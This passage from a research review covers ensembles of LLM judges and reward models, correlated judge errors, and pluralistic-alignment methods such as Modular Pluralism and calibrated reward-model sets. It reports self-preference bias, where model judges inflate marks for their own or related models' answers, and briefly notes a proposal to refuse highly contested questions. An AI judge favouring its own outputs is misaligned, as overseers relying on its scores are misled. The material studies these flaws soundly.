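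The second audit avoids both problems. It covers all 31 panels that five reward models can form, on school mathematics problems with known answers. The generator was very weak, and at least one of its 32 attempts was correct for about 37% of the 120 test problems. Averaging the scores of all five reward models picked a correct attempt for 10.0% of problems, 2.8 percentage points more than single reward models did on average. It also overestimated the chosen attempts less. No other way of combining the scores was reliably better than averaging. CARE picked a correct attempt for 9.2% of problems. Taking the minimum and penalising disagreement each reached 10.8%, which is one problem more than averaging.

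A small DPO pilot in the same study tested whether disagreement between judges is useful for choosing training data. The pilot trained one copy of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on prompts that the judges disagreed about, and another copy on the same number of random prompts. In three pairs of runs, a separate judge scored the first copy higher by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002. The 95% interval for the average difference runs from −0.023 to 0.069, which includes zero, so it remains unclear whether disagreement helps pick out informative prompts.

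### Why the models err together

Sharing a developer explains little of the correlation between models' errors. In Kohli's MNLI panel, the errors of two OpenAI models had a correlation of 0.437, while pairs of models from different families averaged 0.389. The most correlated pair, at 0.603, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different developers. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of independent opinions from 2.18 to 1.93. *SynthAVE* found a larger family effect, with correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them, though some of its pairs were the same model with different prompts.

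Capability may matter more. Kohli cites *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared over 350 models and found that on some benchmarks, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. If that continues, better judges will make fewer mistakes, but a larger fraction of those mistakes will be shared.

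A different design doesn't guarantee different errors either. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied two "decision models", which write no text and only assign probabilities to a fixed list of answers. On 84 of the most confident errors by one of these, Jev, three ordinary language-model judges gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of cases, compared with the 50.3% expected from their usual error rates. For the other, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. No jury that took the median verdict was significantly more accurate than its best member.

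Shared training data is one possible cause. The Decider's developers used an OpenAI model to label some of its training examples, and a close relative of that model was among the three judges. Rao and Callison-Burch also suspect that the judges made some of the same errors because they saw only short descriptions of the criteria, while the human raters had each benchmark's full instructions. Judges that lack the same rule will break it in the same places, and better instructions might fix that without changing any model.

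Model judges can also favour their own answers, a bias called self-preference. Verga and colleagues had models answer questions and compared each judge's marks with those of human annotators. On one dataset, each model that also served as a judge got its most inflated mark from itself. As a judge, GPT-4 also ranked another version of GPT-4 second among chat models, while human voters ranked it fourth. Pooling judges from three model families reduced the bias. On another dataset, the panel's deviations from the human marks had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone. Afrin and Shihab cite work by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) in which judges favoured text from related models even though people rated it no better. Barring a policy from judging its own answers may therefore not remove the bias if a closely related model stays on the panel.

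### Less similar judges and outside checks

Developers can choose judges by how much their errors differ as well as by how accurate they are. Li and colleagues scored every possible panel of five and of seven from their 32 judges, on four datasets. In all eight cases, another panel was more accurate than the panel of the most accurate judges. Replacing one or two of that panel's members raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and a measure of error diversity by 25% to 56%. The removed judges ranked between first and sixth in accuracy, and their replacements between 15th and 32nd. The gains are probably somewhat overstated because Li and colleagues chose and evaluated the panels on the same labelled items, and a developer without labels couldn't make these swaps.

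Where an exact check is available, it is stronger evidence than a judge's vote. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) had seven judges decide whether 3,241 short programs were correct, then ran about a fifth of each program's tests. When the judges split 4–3, the test result replaced one vote on the majority side.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Seven judges | 82.44% |
| Seven judges, with tests on 4–3 splits | 85.62% |
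| Tests alone | 87.60% |

The mixed method ran the tests on only 16.2% of programs, but running them on every program and ignoring the judges worked even better. These tests were an unusually favourable check because they came from the full set that defined correctness, so they could never reject a correct program. In a related comparison, replacing a randomly chosen judge with the test result on every program raised accuracy by 1.8 points but barely changed the effective number of votes. The formula for that number averages over all items, so it can miss a source of information that matters on only a few.

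Replacing one vote can't change a 5–2 or a 7–0 verdict, and 370 of the panel's 569 errors were on votes like these. Using the outside check only where judges disagree therefore misses most of the shared errors. *JuryProbe* (2026) instead proposes checking approved factual claims against evidence when the judges are likely to have missed the same mistake.

Where no exact check exists, a second learned judge is a poor substitute for people. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as possible gold standards and found that the models' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Judges can still reduce the number of human labels needed, but Kohli cites a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, correcting its bias can at best halve that number.

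Using only a few human labels per item can also make a panel's errors look less varied than they are. On MNLI, Li and colleagues' measure of error variety was 4.24 with all 100 human labels per item and 3.35 with five, because any error in the human sample counts against every judge at once.

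## Can separate models represent people who disagree?

A set of reward models can preserve a split in opinion that training on a single reward tends to erase. It is much less certain that any one model in the set represents the views of a real group of people. The methods in this section are designed to preserve disagreement, whereas ensembles meant to cancel errors treat it as noise.

### How a 40% minority disappears

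Suppose 100 people compare two answers about whether schools should ban phones. Sixty prefer answer A, which supports a ban, and 40 prefer answer B, which opposes it. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to the pooled labels scores A higher than B by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, so the gap in reward still reflects how close the vote was.

Most of the damage comes in the next step. Under the usual objective with a KL penalty, the best policy chooses A over B with probability

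σ( (r(A) − r(B)) / β + log( π₀(A) / π₀(B) ) )

If the starting model favours neither answer, the share of A depends only on β:

| KL coefficient β | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% |
| No penalty | 100% | 0% |

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024), Xiao, Li and colleagues call the outcome in the last row preference collapse. They propose a different penalty, which makes the policy reproduce the reward model's probabilities, here 60% and 40%. An ordinary penalty with β = 1 does this only if the starting model gives A and B equal probability. If the starting model had favoured A four to one, A's share would be 86%.

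Many datasets lose minority preferences even earlier because they record only the majority label for each pair, so a 60–40 split looks the same as a unanimous vote.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes a user who is in the minority on formality, detail and style, so a model that follows the majority gets all three wrong for them. If three preferences each split 60–40 and were independent, such a model would fully suit only 22% of people. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues prove in *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) that a single reward can't align a model with sufficiently diverse preferences. Their method instead fits a reward to each group and maximises the result for the worst-off group.

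### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three things that a pluralistic model might do:

- An Overton pluralistic model presents the range of reasonable views. (The name comes from the "Overton window", the set of ideas that the public considers acceptable.) It would explain the cases for and against a phone ban.
- A steerable model answers from a view that the user chooses, such as that of a parent who opposes the ban.
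- A distributional model gives each answer as often as a particular population does. Over many samples, it would support the ban 60% of the time.

A model can succeed at one and fail at another. Listing both sides, for instance, says nothing about how many people are on each.

### Community models that advise a larger one

Feng, Sorensen and colleagues built a system for all three in *Modular Pluralism* (2024). They fine-tuned six copies of Mistral-7B, each on text from one "community": left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning writing, from either news outlets or Reddit. When a user asks a question, each community model writes a comment, and a larger main model uses the comments in one of three ways:

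- For the range of views, it reads all the comments and summarises them in one answer.
- For a chosen view, it picks the comment that best reflects that view and bases its answer on it.
- For a distribution, it calculates the probability of each possible answer once per comment, then takes a weighted average.

The average is d = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₖdₖ, where dᵢ is the main model's distribution after it reads comment i and wᵢ is community i's share of the population. Suppose one community has a weight of 0.6, and its comment leads the main model to support the phone ban with 80% probability. The other community has a weight of 0.4, and its comment leads to a 30% probability of support. The combined probability is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 60%.

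The system uses the community models only while it answers. They don't supply rewards or preference pairs, and the main model's weights never change. The method therefore works with a commercial model whose weights are secret, as long as developers can get its token probabilities when a distribution is needed. If developers remove the community models, the main model behaves exactly as before.

The team ran six tests on four datasets and compared the system with three baselines: the main model alone, the main model with an instruction to reflect diverse views, and a version that consults only one community model. These are results for main models that had already had alignment training:

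| Test | Main model | Alone | Diversity prompt | One community | All communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a stated value, accuracy | Llama 2 13B | 21.0% | 27.9% | 35.0% | **52.2%** |
| | ChatGPT | 60.0% | 65.9% | 45.5% | **73.0%** |
| Following a demographic group, accuracy | Llama 2 13B | 44.8% | 45.6% | 40.3% | **50.8%** |
| | ChatGPT | 53.1% | 48.9% | 46.0% | **56.4%** |
| Matching national opinion, distance | Llama 2 13B | 0.322 | 0.337 | 0.352 | **0.286** |
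| | ChatGPT | 0.435 | 0.390 | 0.418 | **0.316** |

The Jensen–Shannon distance is zero when the model's answers match a country's survey responses exactly. On a set of moral dilemmas, the system's distance from the target distribution was 16.1% lower on average than the best baseline's.

To measure how well answers covered the range of views, a separate language model checked which of the values relevant to a situation appeared in each answer. The system covered 27.8% more of these values than the best baseline with Llama and 50.3% more with ChatGPT. Human annotators also chose its answers as more pluralistic more often than they chose any baseline's.

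### Adding a missing community

The six default communities are Western, so the system's match with national opinion improved more for the United States (25.8%) than for Nigeria (9.3%). To fill this gap, Feng, Sorensen and colleagues trained another community model for each continent on descriptions of cultural norms. Adding the Asian model to the original six reduced the distance from national opinion by an average of 5.2% for Asian countries, and adding the African model reduced it by an average of 6.7% for African countries. The match with other countries stayed about the same in both cases.

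The repair works and does little harm elsewhere, but its effect is small: it changes a distance of about 0.3 by less than 0.02. Each model also represents a whole continent, and the test covered only Japan and India in Asia, and Nigeria and Kenya in Africa.

### Do the community models earn their place?

Modular Pluralism has done less well in later tests. Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025) built *VITAL*, a set of questions about health topics on which people disagree, such as vaccination and organ donation. With all eight aligned models they tried, a plain instruction to reflect diverse views covered more values than Modular Pluralism did. With ChatGPT, coverage was 32.2% with the instruction and 18.1% with Modular Pluralism. Modular Pluralism did relatively better at matching distributions.

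Part of the gap may come from the measure, which checks an answer one sentence at a time and so favours long answers. ChatGPT wrote 11.6 sentences on average with the diversity instruction and 5.2 with Modular Pluralism. But Shetty and colleagues also found that relevant values were lost when the main model summarised the community models' comments. Together, the six community models' comments covered 47.8% of the relevant values, while no aligned main model's final answers covered more than 25.1%. The problem was milder in the original experiments, where the final answer reflected about half of the comments. Six general-purpose models told to play different roles covered 44.2% of the relevant values, so training on community text added less than four percentage points.

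Two successors drop the community models altogether. Zhong, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare*, have a language model invent six personas for each question, such as a "Public Health Steward", and write a comment as each. Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *VISPA*, choose six relevant values from a list of 31, which includes honour, fairness and tradition. They write a comment for each by shifting a model's internal activations in a direction associated with that value. Both teams used the original test cases with Llama 2 13B as the main model:

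| Method | Values covered | Steering accuracy | Distance from target distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular Pluralism | 22.2% | 34.5% | 0.56 |
| Invented personas | 30.0% | **37.7%** | 0.38 |
| Shifted activations | **30.3%** | 37.3% | **0.25** |

The personas had an advantage because DeepSeek-R1 invented them and models newer than Mistral-7B wrote their comments. The activation method used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so its results are a fairer comparison. Neither method uses text from an actual community, though, and a persona's opinion is only a language model's guess at what such a person would think.

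Other researchers train a single model to represent a range of views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to present several views without a separate summariser. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model directly on the percentages from American opinion surveys. The average distance between its answers and the public's was 0.13 on questions it had not seen, compared with 0.22 across the dataset before training. This kind of training can have side effects. A version tuned on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost its creative ability.

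### Reward models that split as people do

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, bring the disagreement back into training. They fit several reward models, each with a weight, and each is meant to train its own policy. The models' weighted vote on a pair of responses should match the split among people:

p̂ = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₖvₖ

average of (p̂ − p*)² ≤ ε

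Here vⱼ is 1 if reward model j scores the first response higher and 0 otherwise. The weights αⱼ add up to 1, p* is the fraction of people who prefer the first response, and ε is the permitted error. The average runs over prompts and pairs of responses from the starting model.

In the phone example, a single reward model that favours A has p̂ = 1, so its squared error is 0.4² = 0.16. Two models that rank the answers in opposite orders, weighted 0.6 and 0.4, together have no error.

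Finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method exists unless a famous conjecture in computer science is false. But an approximate set can be small, however many people it represents. The proof works like an opinion poll. Pick k people at random and give each one's preferences to a reward model. The squared error of their vote is then p*(1 − p*)/k on average, which is never more than 1/(4k), so

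k = 1/(4ε), rounded up

reward models are enough. For a typical error of 10 percentage points, ε is 0.01 and k is 25. With eight models the guarantee is about 18 points. The theorem shows only that such a set exists, because nobody knows any person's preferences over every possible response.

In practice, Halpern and colleagues build the set one model at a time:

1. They train a reward model on the fraction of annotators who preferred each response, not on majority labels.
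2. For every pair, they subtract the set's current vote from that fraction.
3. They train the next reward model on what is left over.
4. They adjust all the weights to fit the data as closely as possible, then return to step 2.

If the first model votes for A, the remainder is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. The next model's output can't go below zero, so training pushes it towards zero, which favours B. Step 4 can then move the weights towards 0.6 and 0.4.

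The team trained sets of eight reward models from Llama 3 8B on four datasets. Three of the datasets contain human votes, averaging 3.5 to 7.6 annotators per pair. In the fourth and largest, the ten annotators are reward models. On new prompts, two to four models were enough to beat the best possible score for a single reward model that always votes with the majority, and the gains tapered off at around six models.

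That benchmark is easier to beat than it sounds, because the single model can only vote 0 or 1. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model that scored one response 0.41 points above the other would predict the 60–40 split. The better argument for several models is that each can then train a policy with a consistent point of view. Halpern and colleagues had each reward model rank 100 responses to a prompt, but did not train policies. The rankings differed, but the top choices were often close in substance. For a question about whether the Bible is based on facts, all five reward models shown ranked a cautious, neutral answer first, though the answers differed in tone and emphasis.

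Preference data may miss some disagreement because people can't vote for a view that no candidate response expresses. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that models' default responses are too alike to reveal many human preferences, and introduced a dataset with deliberately varied responses. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 of its prompts, which also reduces sampling noise. With only four annotators, a true 60–40 split would look unanimous about 16% of the time.

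### Who counts as a community?

Developers decide how to divide people, for example by politics or continent. Feng, Sorensen and colleagues reply that anyone can add another community model. They concede that a hateful group could add one too, and that a badly chosen pool of models might reinforce stereotypes.

Halpern and colleagues avoid the choice by using no group labels, but then nobody can say whom a given reward model represents. Suppose people split 60–40 on both phones and school uniforms. The vote fractions would be the same whether the two minorities were the same people or had no members in common. A reward model might therefore represent a combination of opinions that no actual person holds.

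A model that matches overall opinion can also be seriously wrong about the groups within it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives the example of two groups of equal size, one 80% in favour of an option and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still gets the overall figure of 50% right.

Jo objects that Modular Pluralism assumes a small model trained on a community's text represents that community rather than caricaturing it, and that this assumption is hard to test. Newspapers and Reddit posts come from the people who write most, who may hold stronger views than their neighbours. Wu and Bodhwani suggest including questions on which the groups barely differ, which is a useful check because a model that produces disagreement there is exaggerating. Halpern and colleagues similarly say that personas often give stereotyped answers,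 and argue that reward models fitted to real votes are a better basis for representing people.

Some minority views may also be too extreme to include. Halpern and colleagues prove that developers can remove reward models that disagree with nearly everyone without ruining the calibration, but the guarantee is weak. With ε = 0.01, even a setting that lets developers discard up to half the total weight removes only models that disagree with a random person on more than 88% of pairs in the dataset where people agree most. The threshold is higher on the other three datasets.

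### When there can be only one answer

Even with separate models, someone has to choose how much weight each view gets. Modular Pluralism uses population shares, such as the proportions of registered Democrats, Republicans and independents, but only when it predicts a distribution. In a written summary, the main model determines how much space each view gets, without any recorded numerical weights.

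Giving each community's model equal weight isn't neutral either, because a community's influence then depends on how developers draw the groups. If they split one of two communities into newspaper readers and Reddit users, that side's share of the influence rises from half to two thirds, although nobody has changed their mind. Wu and Bodhwani add that no weighting can represent a community that has no model in the pool.

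One option that Halpern and colleagues offer is to draw a policy at random in proportion to its weight. If two policies are weighted 60% and 40% to match the shares of users who prefer their answers, only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of users get the answer they prefer. Always giving the majority's answer would satisfy 60%. Random draws seem fair to the minority and still present its views, which is valuable for stories or brainstorming, but they don't direct those views to the people who hold them. Letting users choose a policy could satisfy nearly everyone, but it risks telling people only what they already think. Halpern and colleagues hope to limit this risk by offering a few policies rather than one per person.

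They also accept that matching the public is sometimes the wrong aim. On highly contested questions, they recommend a neutral answer or even a refusal, but warn that neutral wording can be biased too. Deciding which questions are that contested is another choice about whose views count, and it can't be settled by calibration. *Value pluralism and AI value alignment* argues that methods presented as pluralistic or collective can still lack democratic legitimacy, because there are many more possible values and ways of combining them than the methods' designers usually recognise.
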